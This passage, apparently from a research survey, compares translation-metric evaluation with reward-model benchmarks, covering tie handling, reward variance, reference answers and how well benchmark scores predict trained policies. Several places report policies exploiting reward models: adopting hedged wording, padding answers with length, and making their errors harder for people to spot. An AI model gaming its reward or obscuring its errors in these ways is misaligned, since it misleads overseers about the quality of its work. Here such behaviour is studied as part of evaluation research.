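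RewardBench 2's ties domain tests how reward models score equally good answers, using 102 questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The first part of its score checks whether every correct answer scores above every wrong one. The second checks whether the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one is larger than the spread among the correct answers. Suppose a reward model gives 3.0 to "red", 2.0 to "green" and 1.5 to the wrong answer "brown". It passes the first part but fails the second, because the gap is 0.5 and the spread is 1.0.

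*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two abilities that ordinary accuracy mixes together. It treats a score gap of ε or less as a tie, much as tie calibration does for translation metrics. Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two answers scores more than ε higher. Specificity is the probability that two equally good answers score within ε of each other.

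A simple model shows why the two abilities conflict. Suppose that quality comes in whole steps and that the reward equals quality plus an error spread evenly between −½ and +½ step. A better answer then always scores higher, so the reward model is perfectly accurate. With ε measured in steps, the two probabilities for answers at most one step apart are

discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2

specificity = ε(2 − ε)

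With no tolerance, specificity is zero, because two equal answers almost never get exactly the same score. Discriminative ability and specificity have their highest average, 83%, at ε = ⅔, where they are 78% and 89% respectively.

Viswanathan and colleagues measured both abilities in four reward models on the ties domain. Two scores counted as equal if they differed by no more than 10% of the score range for that prompt. The researchers then grouped answers whose scores were probably equivalent and gave each group a single whole-number reward. They estimated each score's uncertainty by running the reward model four times with a few of its connections randomly switched off.

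| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Discriminative ability, grouped | Specificity, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% | 97.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% | 96.0% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% | 82.6% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% | 85.4% | 56.0% |

All four models were good at telling right answers from wrong ones but scored most pairs of correct answers differently. A policy can learn from those differences during training. To show this, the researchers trained a reward model on data in which 80% of pairs favored following instructions and 20% favored hedged wording over equally correct confident wording. The policy soon answered a riddle with "I am a Casino possibly a nightclub or a bar", and it later got worse at following instructions. Grouping the rewards prevented most of this.

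With the four existing reward models, grouping clearly improved 10 of 24 results. The researchers count none of the other 14 as significantly worse, although one run with Skywork V2 collapsed on math.

### Significance and simple baselines

Small differences on RewardBench 2 can easily be due to chance. The precise instructions domain has only 160 prompts and the math domain 183, but each counts for a sixth of the final score. For a reward model that averages about 76%, the standard error is a little over 1 point. Eight of the models that Malik and colleagues list score between 75.3% and 76.7%, so their order means little without further testing. A permutation test like the one in soft pairwise accuracy would help, because comparing two models on the same prompts removes some of the noise.

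PPE includes a scorer that uses only the length of the answer. It chose the correct answer in 46% of pairs on average and in 31% of coding pairs, compared with 69% and 68% for the best reward model overall. A preference for longer answers therefore can't explain good results on this part of the benchmark. The same scorer would be even more useful on the human votes, since voters may prefer longer answers.

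RewardBench 2's focus domain is well suited to the answer-only baseline described earlier. Its bad answers are responses to slightly altered versions of the prompt. A scorer that doesn't see the prompt can't know which version the user wrote, so it should choose the right answer about 25% of the time. A much higher rate would show that the scorer can identify the bad answers by their style.

### Whether accuracy predicts the trained policy

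Benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-n results fairly well. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers, and the models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. *RM-Bench* also found that reward models with higher benchmark scores chose better answers to code and math problems.

The results of reinforcement learning are much harder to predict. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, with 17 reward models. Before this training, it averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

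| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy after PPO | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 from the policy's own model family | 50–69 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| 3 deliberately bad ones from the same family | 6–42 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| 2 from the same family, trained on different prompts | 66–67 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| 3 built on Llama 8B Instruct | 69–73 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

The reward models built on Llama had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 answers, but they barely improved the policy. Tulu and Llama 8B Instruct share a base model, so even a modest difference in ancestry seems to matter. Malik and colleagues recommend training one's own model with the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, instead of using the reward model itself. This is compatible with the earlier advice on independent evaluators, because the reward model can share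 ancestry with the policy as long as the final evaluator doesn't.

These results also show the outlier problem that Mathur and colleagues described. Over all 17 reward models, the benchmark score has a correlation of 0.72 with the policy's result, but without the three deliberately bad models, the correlation is −0.72. For best-of-16, removing those three lowers the correlation from 0.92 to 0.66. The benchmark can identify a terrible reward model for reinforcement learning, but in this experiment it could not identify the best one.

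Frick and colleagues used each of nine popular reward models to label answers for training a policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), a direct alignment method. Users of Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies and three comparison models. Four of the nine policies scored slightly lower than the model they started from. PPE's measures reached a correlation of 0.77 with the policies' scores, while scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with them. But with nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95.

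A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. If so, an average over categories could hide the weakness that the policy exploits.

More recent work also found that a reward model's benchmark score can be a poor predictor of how well it trains a policy. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same policy with two generative reward models that had comparable benchmark scores. The reward rose in both cases, but one policy kept improving while the other collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) tested reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and found that a higher RewardBench score did not always lead to a better policy. The policy trained with the smallest reward model tended to raise its reward by writing longer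 answers. The ranking of reward models in *Personalized RewardBench* had a Spearman correlation of only 0.37 with their results in PPO, although the two other benchmarks it tested had lower correlations.

### Reward variance

One reason accuracy can mislead is that it ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study reward variance, which is the variance of the rewards for the policy's own answers to a prompt. If all the likely answers get nearly the same reward, the policy has little to learn from. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

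(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Suppose a policy is equally likely to give three answers. One reward model scores them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and another scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. Both put the answers in the same order, so their accuracy is identical. The first model's scores have 1,600 times the variance, so the minimum training time is about 12 times longer with the second. The two models would make the same choice in best-of-n, and would give these answers the same advantages under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of each group. Razin and colleagues mainly used RLOO, which doesn't rescale rewards in this way.

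To test the theory, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with six reward models. Another reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for human judgment. One of the six ranked every pair of answers as ArmoRM did but had very low variance, and the policy trained on it improved more slowly than policies trained on less accurate models. These are the correlations with the improvement in true reward after one pass through the data:

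| Property of the reward model | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' answers | −0.51 |
| Variance and accuracy combined | 0.94 |

The negative correlations arise partly because the researchers designed the perfectly accurate model so that policies would learn slowly from it. High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment, with public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance increased that model's own reward the most, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise accordingly. Viswanathan and colleagues add that variance helps only when it separates better answers from worse ones, because with variance among equally good answers the policy learns irrelevant habits.

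Some ranking errors also matter more than others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that a wrong ranking may do no harm if the policy's average reward is above both scores. For example, if the average is 0.5 and a reward model gives 0.2 to the better answer and 0.3 to the worse one, training generally discourages both. An error can even help when a policy often writes mediocre answers and rarely writes excellent ones. A moderately high reward for the mediocre answers can keep the policy writing them for a long time, while a reward that is too low can help it move on to better ones.

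Shang and colleagues modified accuracy so that it ignores an error when all the worse answers score below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models and again used ArmoRM as the standard. The new measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative.

### What translation research has no counterpart for

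WMT ranks metrics by their agreement with people, not by the quality of systems trained on them. Translation researchers have trained policies on particular metrics, and the hotel reviews that BLEURT rewarded show that a metric can agree well with people and still be unsafe as a reward. Frick and colleagues trained a policy with each scorer and then checked which agreement statistic had predicted the results, but WMT's evaluations include no equivalent experiment. Reward variance would also add to these evaluations, because it depends on the policy as well as the scorer. It would be easy to calculate for a QE model by scoring several translations of each source.

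Reinforcement learning researchers have also developed ways to compare two reward functions without training a policy. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one called EPIC, which removes differences that don't affect which behavior is best and then correlates the remaining rewards. The resulting distance puts an upper limit on how much worse a policy trained on one reward function can be when measured by the other. STARC, a later family of measures, also gives a lower limit. Both need true rewards for comparison. These are available in a simulated game, but for a wedding message human ratings would have to replace them.

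## How translation differs from open-ended tasks

The source text determines most of what a translation should contain, and some professionals are trained to check translations. A request for advice or a short story determines much less of the response, and people may disagree about what a good answer is. If translation scorers depend on these advantages, some lessons from translation may not hold for reward models.

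### The same judges on freer tasks

*Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) tested LLM judges on translation and on two open-ended tasks. In the first, 16 language models answered 46 open-ended questions in each of ten languages. One question was a request for a news article about the opening of a shopping complex. In the second, 17 models summarized product and restaurant reviews written in several languages. People rated these outputs from 1 to 7 on separate criteria, such as naturalness and coherence, and the judges followed the same instructions. The table shows how often the judges agreed with people about pairs of systems and pairs of individual outputs.

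| Judge | Open-ended: systems | Open-ended: individual | Summaries: systems | Summaries: individual | Translation: systems | Translation: individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Command A | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.29 |

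The tasks compared different systems, which may explain why open-ended answers appear easier to judge than translations. General language models ranging from Mistral 7B to Gemini 2.5 Pro may be easier to rank than the translation systems, some of which teams had tuned on metrics. The seven-point scale also produces many ties, and the statistic for individual outputs gives credit for matching them.

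Mistral 7B's scores roughly indicate how much the ties matter. It ranked systems almost at random for both open-ended answers and translations, yet it scored 0.45 on individual answers and only 0.29 on individual translations. GPT-4.1, the strong judge, therefore had a larger advantage over it on translations (0.20) than on answers (0.12). The comparison is crude because two judges can produce different numbers of ties.

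The gap between judging systems and judging individual outputs appears in all three tasks. It was especially worrying for summaries. For between four and nine of the models, depending on the criterion, GPT-4.1 gave almost every summary a perfect score. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the judges' good system rankings partly reflect irrelevant properties of the text. Judges can check a summary against its source texts, just as they can a translation, so having a source is not enough to make judging reliable.

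For open-ended answers, judges agreed with people less about naturalness than about coherence or following instructions. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 0.54 on naturalness and 0.59 on the other two. The models also differed most on naturalness.

### What a reference adds in translation

A translation scorer can use a human reference as further evidence of what the source text means. In the 2025 evaluation by Lavie and colleagues, MetricX-25 had a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.727 with references and 0.681 without them when comparing translation systems. On individual translations, its accuracy was 0.539 with references and 0.524 without.

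The o3-based metric TASER shows a larger gap on individual translations, where its reference-based version scored 0.549 and its reference-free version 0.499. Some of this gap must come from another difference between the versions, perhaps the prompt, because the reference-based version also scored higher on the two language pairs that had no references, by 0.528 to 0.493.

A poor reference can do harm. The comparison by Lavie and colleagues described earlier covered five language pairs with good references and three with poor ones. System-level agreement changed as follows from the first group to the second:

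| Scorer | Uses a reference | Change with poor references |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | yes | −0.163 |
| chrF | yes | −0.152 |
| BLEU | yes | −0.151 |
| COMET-22 | yes | −0.043 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | −0.030 |
| mr7.2.1 | no | +0.160 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | +0.199 |
| Command R 7B | no | +0.201 |

Llama 3.1 was not given references, so poor references can't explain its gain, but the difference in languages probably can. The group with good references included Estonian, Icelandic and Egyptian Arabic, while the other group consisted of translation into Russian, Chinese and German, which small language models handle better. The difference in languages may therefore also have contributed to the losses of the metrics that rely most on the reference.

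The English–Russian reference ranked between ninth and eleventh of 19, which could mean that the translation was poor or that the best machines have become very good. Either way, a metric that rewards similarity to the reference will penalize a system for improving on it. Human reference answers for language models will have the same problem wherever the models write better answers than people did.

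### Pseudo-references

A pseudo-reference is a machine translation that takes the place of a human reference. Ten language pairs in WMT's 2026 evaluation had no human references, and *In the Blind* describes how its research team built pseudo-references for these and six other pairs:

1. Seven translation models and language models translated 3,277 documents. With different prompts, this gave up to 26 candidates per document.
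2. Three QE models scored the candidates.
3. A program chose one candidate for each document, and GPT-5.5 edited the choice if it seemed weak.

The first version of the program chose 154 translations that a language detector flagged as in the wrong language, although nine of these were false alarms. Of the 198 translations meant to be in Kazakh, 54 were in another language, nearly always Russian. The QE models had scored fluent Russian above correct Kazakh. Choosing the candidate most similar to the other leading candidates, as in MBR decoding, still left 87 flagged translations, because several candidates in the same wrong language were similar to each other.

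The final program subtracts a penalty from the QE score:

F = z − 3p

Here z is the candidate's standardized MetricX score, and p is the detector's confidence that the candidate is in the wrong language, or 0 if the language is right. Suppose the target language is Kazakh, and a Russian candidate has a z of 1.5 while a Kazakh one has 1.2. If the detector is 90% sure that the first candidate is in Russian, that candidate's score falls to −1.2 and the Kazakh one wins. With this penalty, no flagged translations remained.

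Pseudo-references were good enough for ranking systems with chrF. On 1,363 segments that also had a human translation, the ranking from pseudo-references had a Kendall correlation of 0.83 with human judgments, compared with 0.82 for the ranking from human references. The test covered only six language pairs and one metric.

The pseudo-references varied much more in quality. Those from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within two ESA points of the strongest systems in the evaluation, but those from specialized open translation models scored 14 to 17 points below them. Rankings can still be accurate despite such faults because errors in individual references partly average out.

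Scores based on model-written references favor the models that wrote them, and averaging does not remove this bias. GPT-5.5 supplied 23% of the references and got the highest chrF score of any system, although people ranked it eighth. If developers use one model's answers as references, that model will probably get a similar advantage, and others trained on its outputs may too.

### Reference answers for open-ended prompts

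*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that references can help judge answers to an ordinary mixture of prompts, although the wedding invitation example suggested they would be nearly useless for open-ended answers. The study used BLEU to compare each answer in about 900 pairs from Chatbot Arena with five references written by language models. BLEU picked the answer that people preferred 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer.

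One prompt asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The better answer and the reference both gave the figure 6.1 billion and used the same two language labels. Many prompts have a fact or format that most good answers share, even when the rest of the wording can vary.

Agreement depended heavily on the quality of the references. It was above 72% with a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, but only 60.9% with one from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, which was worse than choosing by length. BLEU also did badly on mathematics, where two correct solutions can look very different.

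Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as a training reward. These are average scores on four instruction-following benchmarks:

| Model | Before | Trained to copy references | BLEU as reward | Reward model as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

Random rewards raised the larger Qwen model only to 35.3, so the improvement depended on what BLEU measured. But the training made one pass through 5,000 prompts, so it doesn't show that BLEU would stay safe under the longer optimization that exposed flaws in other metrics.

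### Giving the answer to an LLM judge

An LLM judge can use a reference more flexibly than BLEU because it can recognise the same point in different words. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested this with 11 open-weight judges on five sets of human preferences:

| What the judge received | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| An existing prompt, no reference | 72.3% |
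| An existing prompt and the judge's own reference | 73.3% |
| The same prompt and a reference from GPT-4o | 74.0% |
| A new prompt, no reference | 73.7% |
| A new prompt, a reference from GPT-4o and instructions for using it | 79.1% |

Adding a reference to an existing prompt helped only slightly. It helped much more to also add instructions to check facts against the reference and mark down anything beyond what it contained. The second instruction is risky because an answer could lose marks for a useful point that GPT-4o left out of the reference. The judges also agreed with each other more often when they had the reference (81.4% against 76.6%), but they would also agree if the reference led them all to the same mistake.

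References also helped in training. Shi and colleagues had two small language models judge their own answers and learn from the results. With references from DeepSeek-V3, the trained models scored on average 5.3 points higher on AlpacaEval and 3.6 points higher on Arena-Hard than without references. They did about as well as models trained with ArmoRM, a reward model trained on preference data.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick and colleagues, 2025) examines the limits of LLM judges that have no human reference answer. Its data include business and finance questions, such as how three methods of reporting ownership in a company differ, and labels showing whether each model's answer was correct. Gehrmann cites the work as evidence that LLM judges, like translation metrics, do worse without a reference.

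A correct answer can help human raters too. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers rated GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with the official answer and the relevant laws in front of them. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.88, and they report that the task didn't require specialized legal expertise. An LLM judge accepted only 3% of the answers people rejected, but it rejected 15% of the answers people accepted, in some cases because a correct answer wasn't specific enough.

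References can mislead a judge when a question has several right answers. If the prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow" and the reference is "red", a strict judge will reject "green". *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes how judges of short factual answers accept too many wrong answers without a reference, but reject correct answers missing from the reference when they rely on it alone. Averaging several judges doesn't help if they all reject the same correct answer.

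Judges may also disregard the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced references with ones that contradicted what the judges had learned in training, and the judges often failed to follow the replacements. This could be useful when the reference is wrong, but it is a serious fault when an expert supplied the reference because the judge's knowledge is out of date.

### Rewards that a program can check

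In mathematics and code, a developer may not need a learned scorer. A program can compare the final answer with a known solution or run the code against tests, which removes such a scorer's biases. Developers call training on these checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If the question is 17 × 24, the reward is 1 for 408 and 0 for anything else, however confidently worded or well formatted the answer is.

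A program that checks for "408" may wrongly reject "four hundred and eight", and a correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning.

The multilingual instruction task included puzzles from the 2024 International Linguistics Olympiad, in which students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from examples. Only the matching and classification questions had exact answers, so Kocmi and colleagues scored the translation questions with chrF, which they think was more generous than the Olympiad's human judges. A task with an official solution may therefore still need an imperfect metric for part of the score.

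Gehrmann accepts that reward models matter less where answers can be checked, and notes that training on such problems has improved models more broadly. Reward models would still be needed for writing wedding messages and giving medical advice. The lessons from translation therefore matter most for tasks between these extremes, where some claims can be checked but overall quality cannot.

### Answers that the judge cannot check

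A bilingual judge has everything needed to check most translations. Checking an answer about a disease or a large program may require research, or knowledge that neither the labeler nor the LLM judge has. Gehrmann cites evidence that reinforcement learning can make a policy's errors harder for people to notice, which would make preference labels less reliable as training continues.

Developers can use a small set of trusted labels to correct an LLM judge's bias. But *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such method can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. An evaluation that needs 1,000 expert labels without the judge would still need at least 500 with it. This limits how much statistical correction can help in evaluating the newest models, which may be more accurate than any available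 judge.

Translation has this problem too. Many languages have few qualified annotators, and a judge who doesn't know Kazakh well can't reliably check a Kazakh translation. The remedy in both fields is to give the judge more information, such as a reference, the relevant documents or the result of running the code.

### Preferences that differ for good reasons

Translation researchers usually treat disagreement between annotators as error. For open-ended answers, two people may disagree without either being wrong. Suppose 60% of users always prefer a short answer and 40% always prefer a detailed one. A reward model trained on their choices learns a difference of

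ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

in favor of the short answer. It would learn the same difference if every user chose the short answer 60% of the time. The comparisons alone don't distinguish two groups with firm preferences from one group that barely cares, and more of them won't help. A policy trained on this reward will tend to give everyone short answers.

Open-ended tasks also differ from translation because the right reward can depend on the developer's rules. One company may want its model to discuss drug doses, while another wants it to refer the user to a doctor, so one should reward an answer that the other should penalize. Gehrmann concludes that reward models built for such rules are not comparable with each other, and questions whether general benchmarks are useful for them.

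That conclusion doesn't hold for many parts of an answer. Both companies want the arithmetic to be right and the instructions followed, and a benchmark can test those separately from refusals. Translation also depends partly on the client, who may require Cyrillic script or prefer a free translation to a literal one. Developers could use methods from translation quality estimation where people agree on a standard, and state their own rules where people disagree.

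Scoring many tasks with one model is harder to avoid. In the multilingual instruction task, Llama 4 Maverick agreed with people on 89% of system pairs for summaries and 83% for open-ended answers, and its score for translation was 0.72. A developer therefore has to test a reward model on each kind of task it will score. WMT ran the task again in 2026, so researchers can make such comparisons there too.

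### Shared methods, separate models

Gehrmann argues that research on metrics and research on reward models should share methods but remain separate fields, with their own models and benchmarks. One reason is Goodhart's law, since a scorer used to train a policy can't fairly evaluate it. A single set of benchmarks could also create a monoculture, in which developers all optimize for the same few tests and neglect everything else.

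MetaMetrics, a method for combining several metrics, shows how the two fields could share methods. It scored highly both in WMT's 2024 metrics task and on RewardBench, but with a different model for each. Gehrmann recommends testing new methods on both kinds of benchmark. Metrics researchers could also learn from reward modelers, who replace outdated models more quickly.

Recent results weaken the case for building a separate model for each task. Guttmann and colleagues found that small general language models ranked translation systems better than dedicated metrics did. The strongest general models also led WMT's 2026 ranking for individual translations. GPT-4.1 was first or joint first at ranking systems in all three tasks of the multilingual instruction evaluation. If one model is the best available judge of translations, summaries and news articles, building a weaker one for each task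 seems wasteful.

Separate fields also don't guarantee independent scorers, because a translation metric and a reward model can be derived from the same model. Two teams can safely use the same model if one uses it as a reward and the other uses it to evaluate policies that never trained on it. The danger in Goodhart's law arises within a project, so the scorer that trains a policy should be separate from the scorer that evaluates it. The monoculture argument is a better reason to keep several benchmarks, though they could all come from one field.
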